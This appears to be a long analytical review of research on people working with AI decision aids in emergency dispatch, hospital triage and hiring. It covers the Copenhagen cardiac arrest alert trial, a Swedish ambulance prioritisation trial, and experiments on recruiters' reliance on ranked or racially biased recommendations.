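Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, had no practice and never found out the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants received the right answers. Results were somewhat better in those conditions (0.12 compared with −0.17), but neither figure clearly differs from zero. Someone who has used the same tool for two years may do better than these participants, but only if she learns how her decisions turned out.

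### Is the better of the two the right standard?

The law or an organisation's own policy often requires a person to make the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases it is reasonable to compare the combination with the person alone. Most systems pass this easier test, including the one at Mount Sinai, where nurses and a model together were more accurate than the nurses alone but no better than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may be worth including because she can prevent rare, very serious errors, even if she lowers average accuracy.

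An organisation needs to compare the team with both the person alone and the machine alone. An ambulance service can use the first comparison to decide whether to buy the machine. The second shows how much accuracy the service loses by letting staff override the machine, which was 20 cases per 1,000 in the first example. The service may decide to accept that loss, for instance because a caller can argue with a person, but it needs the second comparison to know how large the loss is.

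Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise the use of complementarity as a test on its own. The test only compares the team with its members, so a person who is right 40% of the time and a machine that is right 45% of the time would pass by reaching 48% together, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. A team can also improve on average while doing worse for some group of people. The test ignores how much work the gain took, and one more correct answer per thousand calls isn't worth an extra minute on every call. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as its stability when the software changes.

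### What the person has to add

A person can correct a machine only if she has information it lacks or makes different mistakes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) compares a standard risk score with emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. The score did at least as well as the doctors overall, but their decisions contained useful information that it lacked. A person who is less accurate than a machine can therefore still have information that would improve its predictions.

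Cases where a person and a machine together beat either alone may be uncommon. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a language model, and more than 420 people recruited online on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have raised the score to only about 78%. The researchers' best automatic rule for choosing reached 69.3%.

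The participants were not experts, and a clinician listening to a live call has information that people answering an online quiz lack. But people can also become less able to correct a machine's errors once they see its answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors were more like the model's when they had its help.

The person also has to tell which cases to contest. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline had some of this ability. They were less likely to follow the machine when it displayed a wrong risk score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging for emergency work, which also relies on people interpreting phone calls. But it does not show that most of the overrides were right, because a reviewer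 can be much better than chance at finding errors and still be wrong in most overrides.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which people were usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. But some people do better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Adding details such as a defendant's homelessness or a pretrial officer's advice improved a model's predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for the others. The better judges may have been using those details well, although 62 judges are too few to be sure.

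### Confidence figures and explanations

A reviewer who can see how confident the machine is could decide which cases to contest by following whichever of them is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this rule can fail even if both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that when either claims 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time.

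Suppose a clinician is 90% sure about each of 100 decisions and is right about 90 of them, so her confidence is accurate. If the machine disagrees with her only on the ten she gets wrong, following whoever is more confident would still mean choosing her wrong answer each time, unless the machine was more than 90% sure.

Any fixed rule that uses only the two confidence figures, such as averaging them, has the same problem. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. The exception is that someone who is always right when she claims to be certain can safely override the other party. A person assigned only to catch obvious blunders comes close to this standard.

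The proof concerns the worst case, so such rules may still work well in many workplaces. To find out whether one does, or whether its staff's overrides are right often enough, an organisation needs a record of past disagreements and of who turned out to be right.

Experiments with confidence displays have had mixed results:

- In Xu and colleagues' data, the model's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so it was little use as a warning.
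- *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the machine's real accuracy but was not enough to improve their joint decisions.
- *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) finds that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the figure on the screen. This can help someone who is overconfident, but it also weakens one of the few signs a reviewer has that she knows better.
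- In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) finds that clinicians agreed less with the machine and took longer when it displayed low confidence. An oncologist can spare the extra time more easily than someone handling an emergency call.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence figures from the AI made a significant difference. Their 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and they did not correct for how many they made.

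Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to rely more on its predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests that explanations help when people can check them against what happened. With explanations but no feedback on outcomes, people and machines together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (0.3), though this estimate rests on only 24 comparisons and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the 74 papers tested feedback by giving it to only some participants.

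If the pattern is real, emergency staff have a better chance than recruiters of learning when to trust an explanation, because they more often find out whether the machine was right.

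## Alerts and urgency recommendations in emergency work

Researchers can check a machine's cardiac arrest alerts against what the ambulance crew found, and they can compare dispatchers who see the alerts with dispatchers who don't. A Danish team made this comparison in a randomised trial in Copenhagen. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial of any method for helping call-takers recognise an arrest.

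Recognising a cardiac arrest matters because the call-taker can then explain to a bystander how to give CPR, pressing on the patient's chest to keep some blood moving. According to Safer Care Victoria's *Saving CARDIAC ARREST patient lives with artificial intelligence* (2020), fewer than 1% of patients survive if the call-taker misses the arrest and no bystander gives CPR.

### The Copenhagen trial

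Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that analysed live calls to Denmark's emergency number, 112. The Copenhagen service takes about 130,000 such calls a year. About 70% of its dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics, and all have six weeks of extra training.

The program turned the sound of the call into text and then classified the text, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes. It used both the caller's answers and the dispatcher's questions, according to *To explain or not to explain?*. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a preset threshold, the program could put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen, but it gave no reason.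 Dispatchers could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The servers were too small and often went down, so the program analysed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls. It flagged 5,847 of them, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of those. In 2,581 calls the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other 2,661 the program recorded it without showing it. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call.

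The researchers then checked every call against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and removed 4,588 of them, 4,283 of which were false alarms. The other 305 included repeat calls about the same patient, calls from the police, arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew, and arrests where someone had started CPR before calling. That left 654 arrests for the main comparison.

| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
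|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the paper reports the main result inconsistently. Its results table gives 93.7% for the alert group, while the text gives 93.1%, which matches 296 out of 318. One sentence also swaps the groups' counts of recognised arrests, giving 304 to the alert group and 296 to the other. The published p-value for the main comparison is 0.15, but a standard test on 296 of 318 against 304 of 336 gives about 0.23. The corrections don't change the conclusion.

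### Why the trial could hardly show a gain

The researchers planned for a gain of 10 percentage points, which was the gap between the program and the dispatchers in an earlier study of recorded calls. But the dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without seeing the alerts, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points.

Across all the calls the program analysed, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests. Their rate in the trial was higher because the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged, which left out those that both the program and the dispatcher missed. In the flagged calls, people presumably said the things that callers and dispatchers usually say about an arrest, and experienced dispatchers notice those too. The program may even have picked up the dispatcher's own suspicion, since it also analysed her questions.

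The result therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit. The measured gain was 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 6.8. A gain at the upper end would mean that the alerts helped dispatchers recognize most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. If the alerts had helped them recognize half of those arrests, a trial of this size would have had only about a two in three chance of finding a significant difference.

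Blomberg and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls without one, which would shrink the difference further.

The program reached its threshold after about 1.4 minutes on average, roughly 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. In the control group, where nobody saw the alert, the gap was 22 seconds. Dispatchers who saw an alert therefore seem to have waited until they were convinced themselves. Australia's Heart Foundation estimates that each minute of delay lowers survival by 10%, so a 20-second delay would lower it by about 3%.

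### Why five alerts in six were false

The program recognised a larger share of cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also wrongly flagged more of the other calls. Of the 169,049 calls it analysed, 1,110 were about cardiac arrests, or 0.66%, which Blomberg and colleagues round to 0.7%.

| | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
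| Arrests found, out of 1,110 | 944 | 860 |
| False alarms, out of 167,939 other calls | about 4,366 | about 672 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The 17.8% follows from the formula for positive predictive value:

(0.850 × 0.0066) ÷ [(0.850 × 0.0066) + (0.026 × 0.9934)] = 0.0056 ÷ 0.0314 = 0.178

Because there are about 151 other calls for every arrest, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% produces about four false alarms per arrest. At the same sensitivity, the program would need a false-alarm rate below 0.6% for half of its alerts to be right. The 17.8% share of correct alerts may be slightly too high, because the trial counted 5,847 flagged calls, more than the 5,310 that these rates imply.

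Over the 16 months, the centre displayed about five of these alerts a day, shared among all the staff on duty, and four of the five were false. A dispatcher would rarely have seen an alert turn out to be right, and the screen showed no explanation to help her judge one.

### What it would cost to follow every alert

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, including the hidden ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that didn't. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, raising the total by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

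In 2,764 of the 4,283 false alarms, the dispatcher had sent a full cardiac arrest response anyway, so many of the falsely flagged patients must have sounded gravely ill to the dispatcher. In the remaining 1,519, the dispatcher had not sent a full response.

The figure of 1,519 does not reflect two consequences of accepting an alert. Accepting one also meant sending a vehicle with a doctor, and a city has far fewer of those than ambulances. A dispatcher who believes a false alert may also tell a relative to give chest compressions to someone whose heart is beating.

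The benefit is uncertain too, because recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival. But the arrests that dispatchers miss may be among the more survivable ones. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that 30% to 60% of patients in cardiac arrest still gasp, which callers and dispatchers often mistake for normal breathing. Arrests with gasping, and those that look like seizures, are harder to recognise, but the patients are more likely to survive. If the program's extra 54 included many such patients, recognising them would probably save more lives than recognising 54 average arrests.

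### Did the dispatchers ignore good advice?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that more training might have helped. This would be under-reliance, which certainly happened in some calls, because dispatchers did not recognise cardiac arrest in 22 patients despite correct alerts.

Besides those 22, the dispatchers who could see alerts also saw 2,122 false ones. How often an alert is right when a dispatcher disagrees with it can be estimated roughly from the trial's figures. Across both groups, following every alert would have changed the dispatcher's decision in about 1,573 calls. The program was right in 54 of those calls (3.4%), and the dispatcher was right in the rest.

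That makes her doubt reasonable, but it doesn't settle what she should do. By the override condition from the previous section, following the alert is still worthwhile if a missed arrest is at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency response. Many people would accept that ratio for a chance of saving a life, but an ambulance service whose vehicles are nearly all busy might not.

The 20-second delay also looks like sensible doubt if dispatchers spent it asking about the patient's breathing, but the trial can't show whether they did. It also didn't test an alert that asked for a second breathing check instead of an immediate ambulance, which would have made a false alarm much less wasteful.

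Dispatchers elsewhere may have more to gain. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite an earlier review in which call-takers recognised 79% of arrests on average, with rates from 46% to 98% across the studies. In a service near the bottom of that range, a program would flag many arrests that the call-taker had not recognised. The program would first need to work there, and it would have to be adapted to the local language and question script.

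### The planned Australian trial

Australia planned a second trial. Ambulance Victoria and Monash University developed a similar system, called AIDE, for calls to the emergency number 000. When they began, Victoria's call-takers were missing 15% to 20% of cardiac arrests, about 1,000 patients a year by Safer Care Victoria's estimate.

The Heart Foundation's account of the project, last updated in April 2022, describes a randomised trial testing whether AIDE improves recognition. On its page about the development work, Safer Care Victoria reported promising early results in August 2021 and expected the final outcomes in March 2022. The page marks the project as completed but gives no final outcomes, and neither organisation reports a result from the trial.

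*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to interview people in the Welsh Ambulance Service about the safety of cardiac arrest alerts and to write a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Two of the six authors work for Corti, a Danish company. The plan could uncover hazards before anyone relies on the alerts, but it was not meant to measure whether they find more arrests.

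The research is still limited. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three studies on recognising a cardiac arrest or starting the emergency response.

### A Swedish trial of which patient goes first

The most informative later trial concerned a different decision, which patient should get an ambulance first when several are waiting and only one is free. Dispatchers in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, often face this choice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine score could help them make it.

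The patients were adults whom a nurse had rated as needing an ambulance without lights and sirens. Their median age was 77, and the typical wait was about 45 minutes. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score and showed in red or orange how confident the program was. In the other half, the program calculated the scores but did not display them. Before deciding, dispatchers in both groups talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

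The program used the answers recorded during the call, the nurse's notes, and facts such as the patient's age. It predicted four things:

- abnormal findings when the crew first examined the patient
- a drive to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the crew
- admission to hospital or death

It then added these predictions together with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A choice counted as right if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score was highest, or tied for highest, when a crew or hospital first measured it. This avoided giving the program an advantage, because it had not been trained to predict that score.

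| Who chose the first patient | Right choice |
|---|---|
| Chance | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the machine score | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the machine score | 68.3% |
| The machine score alone (estimate) | 72.2% |

The dispatchers did somewhat better with the score, but the evidence is fragile. The p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. The researchers stopped at 1,245 choices instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis.

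The two groups were also uneven, with 660 choices in one and 585 in the other. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again when it put them in the group without a score. The researchers had programmed the system to prevent this by keeping the same patients in the same group, but dispatchers could get round that by adding another patient. Of the 350 randomisations the researchers excluded for breaking the rules, 200 had started in the group without a score. Age and sex were similar in the two groups, so the bias was probably small.

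Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, the Swedish ones used the advice. They sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't see the program's choice. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was also shorter, at 96 seconds compared with 202, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. In Sweden, the ambulance was going to someone anyway, so following the program never meant an extra trip. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted dispatchers in the middle of a call. The Swedish dispatchers were also only 7 points better than chance on their own, so the program didn't have to be very good to help them, while the Copenhagen dispatchers recognised nine out of ten of the flagged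 arrests unaided.

Still, Spangler and colleagues estimated after the trial that following the program every time would have raised the share of right choices from 68.3% to 72.2%. Dispatchers overrode its advice about 126 times in 660, so by this estimate the overrides lost about 26 more right choices than they gained. Nobody knows how dispatchers would behave if the service required them to follow the score.

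The confidence colours made little difference to how often dispatchers followed the program's choice, although they were a useful guide to its accuracy. The choice was right 78.5% of the time when the program showed red for high confidence and 67.4% when it showed orange. Dispatchers followed it 81.7% and 80.3% of the time.

The trial doesn't show whether any patient lived longer or recovered better. It excluded the most urgent patients to limit the risk of harm, and its dispatch centres use trained nurses, which many other centres don't.

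### A machine's urgency rating at the triage desk

At the hospital, a nurse rates the patient's urgency, usually on a five-level scale where 1 is the most urgent. Researchers have built many programs to help, but Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies published up to April 2026 and judged the programs' effect on patients poorly defined. They also found that generative AI tended towards over-triage. ChatGPT Health erred in the other direction, under-triaging half of the written emergencies in the test described earlier, so the direction of the error probably depends on the system and the cases.

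The largest test in real use took place in three emergency departments in one American health system, and Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to estimate the tool's value to the hospitals and reports its main effects on urgency ratings and patient flow.

The tool, TriageGO, uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the risks of dying in hospital or needing intensive care, of needing emergency surgery, and of being admitted. It recommends level 1 or 2 when the first two risks are high enough. It uses the risk of admission only to sort the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5, which limits the harm from using admission as a substitute for urgency.

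The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language, and the nurse makes the final decision. The hospitals introduced the tool one at a time between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each hospital with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
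| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the total minus the other levels. The number of patients rated most urgent hardly changed, although total visits rose by about 9%. The main change was that many more patients received a low urgency rating. Hospitals often send those patients to a separate fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed. Patients at level 3 usually wait longest.

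A large shift towards lower ratings is good if nurses had been over-triaging but dangerous if some of the patients moved down were seriously ill, and the totals look the same in either case. To tell the difference, a hospital has to compare how many of the patients who died, needed intensive care or went to emergency surgery had been rated 3, 4 or 5 before and after the change. Levin and colleagues do not repeat those counts, because their paper is about time and money.

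The totals also don't show variation between nurses. A few cautious nurses might have changed their ratings a great deal while the rest did not change theirs, or all of them might have changed a little. A hospital that wants the tool to make ratings more consistent should compare the spread of nurses' ratings for similar patients, since the average can shift without the spread shrinking.

### How much of the change came from the tool?

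There was no comparison group of hospitals working without the tool over the same months, so other changes at that time could have contributed to the result. Staffing and patient numbers were unsettled in the years after the first waves of Covid-19. The before and after periods at each hospital also fell in different seasons, because each lasted only 180 days. The hospitals started using the tool at different times, which makes a single outside event less likely to explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

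After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Levin and colleagues say that this freed enough capacity for 9.6% more visits, but their adjusted estimate accounts for only part of that increase. If the total hours of care stay the same, cutting the median stay from 311 minutes to about 295 makes room for about 5% more patients. The full 19-minute fall would make room for about 6.5%. The rest of the growth must have had other causes, such as longer total hours of care or more people seeking it.

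The estimated financial gain depends heavily on assumptions about the hospital's costs. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, and Levin and colleagues attribute $0.9 million of extra operating margin to that rise if costs increase with every visit, or $12.6 million if costs are mostly fixed. For a hospital with more demand than it could meet, the break-even price of a tool that raised efficiency by 5% would be $4.69 per visit on the first assumption and $66.02 on the second.

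Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Johns Hopkins University, where the tool was developed, licensed it to Radiometer, a Danaher Corporation subsidiary. Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties and work for another Danaher subsidiary, and Danaher funded the economic paper. Taylor declares research funding from Beckman Coulter, which Danaher also owns. In a talk published by Beckman Coulter, *Rooting Out Sepsis Using Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, Hinson says that he was chief medical officer of the university start-up that developed such products and that Beckman Coulter bought the company.

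Taylor and Hinson also co-wrote the *NEJM AI* study. The researchers declared these interests, which don't make the findings wrong but are a good reason to want an independent trial that assigns the tool to some shifts or hospitals at random.

### The Infermedica comparison

A study from Istanbul, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), claims much larger benefits. It compared three ways of rating urgency in 18,000 adults, 6,000 per method, at one very busy public hospital in October 2024. One was Infermedica, a commercial program that takes the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, asks further questions and recommends an urgency category. The others were the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in the United States, and the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts widely used in Europe.

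| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester Triage System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 14.95 minutes | 25.06 minutes | 34.94 minutes |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Boğa also reports that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. But the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the study worked, so this result alone is a weak reason for hospitals to buy the software.

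According to the abstract, the study randomised patients equally among the three systems, but according to the discussion, its observational design prevents any conclusion about cause. The order of events is also unclear. The study excluded people who visited more than once during the period or were later transferred elsewhere, and did so before selecting the 18,000 patients and dividing them into groups. Nobody can know these things when a patient arrives at the triage desk. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, as an analysis of routine records with no intervention beyond normal care. Yet according to the paper, nurses had 24 hours of training and then used three systems, none of which was the hospital's normal one.

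Even if patients were allocated at random, the groups weren't comparable. Boğa sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their vital signs on arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis, using the same definitions for all three study groups. In the Manchester group, 20.0% were at poor risk, compared with 9.9% in the Infermedica group. With 6,000 patients in each, chance could not produce such a gap. Boğa suggests that it may reflect more accurate triage, but a triage system can't change a patient's blood pressure on arrival. If the figures are right, the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with, which would explain at least part of their higher death rate. The study also excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate threat to life, for whom a triage error matters most.

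Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 records from each group, but the results table lists 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. The 0.93% error rate listed for Infermedica would be 2.8 records out of 300. If the doctors found about 3 errors in one group and 8 in another, chance could easily explain the difference, but the table lists it as highly significant.

The satisfaction scores are even stranger. Every score in the Infermedica group was between 8 and 10, and every score in the Manchester group was between 6 and 8. In each group, the standard deviation is almost exactly what it would be if equal numbers of patients had given each of the three possible scores. Real patients usually include a few who are very dissatisfied and a few who are very satisfied, whichever system the nurse used. Until the hospital publishes the underlying records, a buyer should give the study no weight.

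## Machine shortlists and recommendations in hiring

A recruiter receives a ranked list of applicants before she has read about any of them, whereas a dispatcher who receives a cardiac arrest alert is already listening to the caller and forming her own opinion. The ranking determines which applicants the recruiter looks at first and, if she stops before the end of the list, which ones she doesn't look at.

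Suppose 60 of 200 applicants for a bookkeeping job could do it well, and a recruiter reads down the list until she has 20 good candidates to interview. If the list is in random order, she will need to read about 66 applications. If a program puts capable people near the top, she may need to read only 25 or 30. Either way, the firm interviews 20 good candidates and hires a competent bookkeeper. Apart from her reading time, the order changes only which 40 capable applicants are not invited. If the program marks down applicants without a certificate, a woman who kept her family's accounts for nine years may be ranked 140th, too low for the recruiter to reach her application.

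When a machine's list underrates a good applicant, nothing that happens later reveals the mistake, whereas a second call often reveals that a dispatcher has underrated a patient. A recruiter who wanted 20 good candidates and got them has no reason to suspect the list. Her only clue would be that she had to read more applications than a better list would have required, and she has no better list to compare it with.

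### How far people look past the ranking

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, recorded every click that 93 people made while choosing applicants from a ranked list. About 90% of the participants were students, mostly of psychology. Participants used a mock-up of a recruitment dashboard and believed that an AI had produced its contents. They chose and ranked the best five of ten applicants, first for a marketing post and then for a post running a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each.

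The researchers planted three errors in each ranking, placing two applicants too high and one too low. The opening page showed only the ranking, the scores and a few keywords. To catch the errors, participants had to open an applicant's own page, which covered education, abilities and personality.

In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no applicant's page, and all 31 contained errors. Thirteen people did this in both tasks and five only in the first. In the other selections, participants paid most attention to the top-ranked applicants. The machine's first choice was the most viewed applicant for 36 people in the first task and 20 in the second, compared with about nine per applicant if attention had been spread evenly. The applicants ranked eighth to tenth got the least attention.

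Someone choosing five people out of ten can reasonably look hardest at the top of the list, where the likely choices are. People may also click on the first applicant while they learn how a dashboard works, which would fit the fall from 36 to 20. No group saw the same applicants in random order, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the pattern came from the ranking. Malin and colleagues recommend unranked lists but didn't test one.

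Participants who viewed each applicant about the same number of times made better selections, partly because they opened more pages. The link was modest, and the researchers' statistical model explained only 11% of the variation in selection quality. Careful people may both search evenly and judge well, in which case making a careless person search evenly would help less than the figures suggest.

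Before the tasks, the researchers warned some participants that the system could make errors. They told others that data protection law made them responsible for their choices and that they would have to justify them. Malin and colleagues stress that neither message changed the link between searching evenly and making good selections. But participants who were warned about errors opened more pages. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on how many pages people opened.

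### When the machine is more accurate

People may also check less when they have good reason to trust the machine. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance website at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged only whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a set level. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every applicant's real maths score.

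He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three machines, and told those with a machine how accurate it was. One machine was always right, one was right about 85% of the time and one about 75%. For the first 12 applications, the recruiters learned after each decision whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32, for which they got no feedback.

All three machines improved the recruiters' decisions on average. Compared with recruiters who had the 75% machine, those with the 85% machine followed their machine more often, spent less time on each application, and were less accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the count of right and wrong decisions. The difference may therefore partly reflect how sure the recruiters were rather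 than how often they were right. The summary in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* leaves out this distinction.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. The machine estimates the probability that an applicant is good enough. The recruiter can accept its suggestion without effort, or check the application herself, which takes some effort but always gives the right answer. She checks only when the chance that the suggestion is wrong is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth to her. In the worked example below, half the applicants are good enough and that fraction is a tenth, so she checks whenever the machine's suggestion has less than a 90% chance of being right.

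| Machine alone, right | Applications out of 1,000 that she accepts unchecked | Wrong decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 200 | 10 |
| 87.5% | 594 | 16 |
| 97% | 904 | 7 |

The 87.5% machine's unchecked suggestions are more reliable on average than the 75% machine's, but she checks so many fewer that more errors get through. At 97%, the machine makes so few errors that her lack of checking hardly matters. She is behaving sensibly throughout. Moving from the 75% machine to the 87.5% one saves her nearly 400 checks and adds six wrong decisions, and an employer who pays for her time might also be happy with that.

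The model exaggerates the benefit of a bad machine because it assumes that a recruiter's check never fails. Under that assumption, a useless machine would lead to perfect decisions, because the recruiter would check everything. In the experiment, however, the recruiters with no machine were the least accurate group.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference in results between the machines that were 85% and 75% accurate. They tended to think for themselves, which helped when the machine was often wrong. With the machine that gave the true answer, they did worse than less experienced recruiters because they kept departing from its answers. Similarly, in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study, managers who overrode a job test hired people who left sooner.

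### Reviewers who copied a racial preference

Besides checking the machine's accuracy, a reviewer might notice that it favours one group of applicants, and many employers count on reviewers to do so. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited people in the United States through a research website and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers made the fifth candidate unqualified so that they could discard answers from participants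 who weren't paying attention.

ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could pick four real contenders of similar quality for each job. The candidates' names and roles in organizations, such as treasurer of a Black student association, indicated their race.

Each participant completed four scenarios. The first had no AI. The other three, in random order, showed recommendations that the researchers had made up to simulate an AI with no racial preference, a moderate one or a severe one. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers took the moderate level from three real language models that had ranked résumés for these jobs. The resulting gaps were far larger than the few percentage points that Gao and colleagues found in chatbots' yes-or-no answers.

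Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. The table gives the estimated share of decisions in which two of the three people chosen were white.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates (74–77% of the time) | 75% | 70% |
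| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI moderately favoured one group, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it strongly favoured one group, participants followed its recommendations between 85% and 91% of the time, whichever group it favoured.

The 90% figure is the share of decisions in which the group the AI favored got most of the interviews, not its share of the interviews. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to choose two from one group and one from the other. So when the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, the gap between equally qualified people was still large, with white candidates having about a 95% chance of an interview and non-white candidates about 55%. Without the AI, both would have had about a 75% chance.

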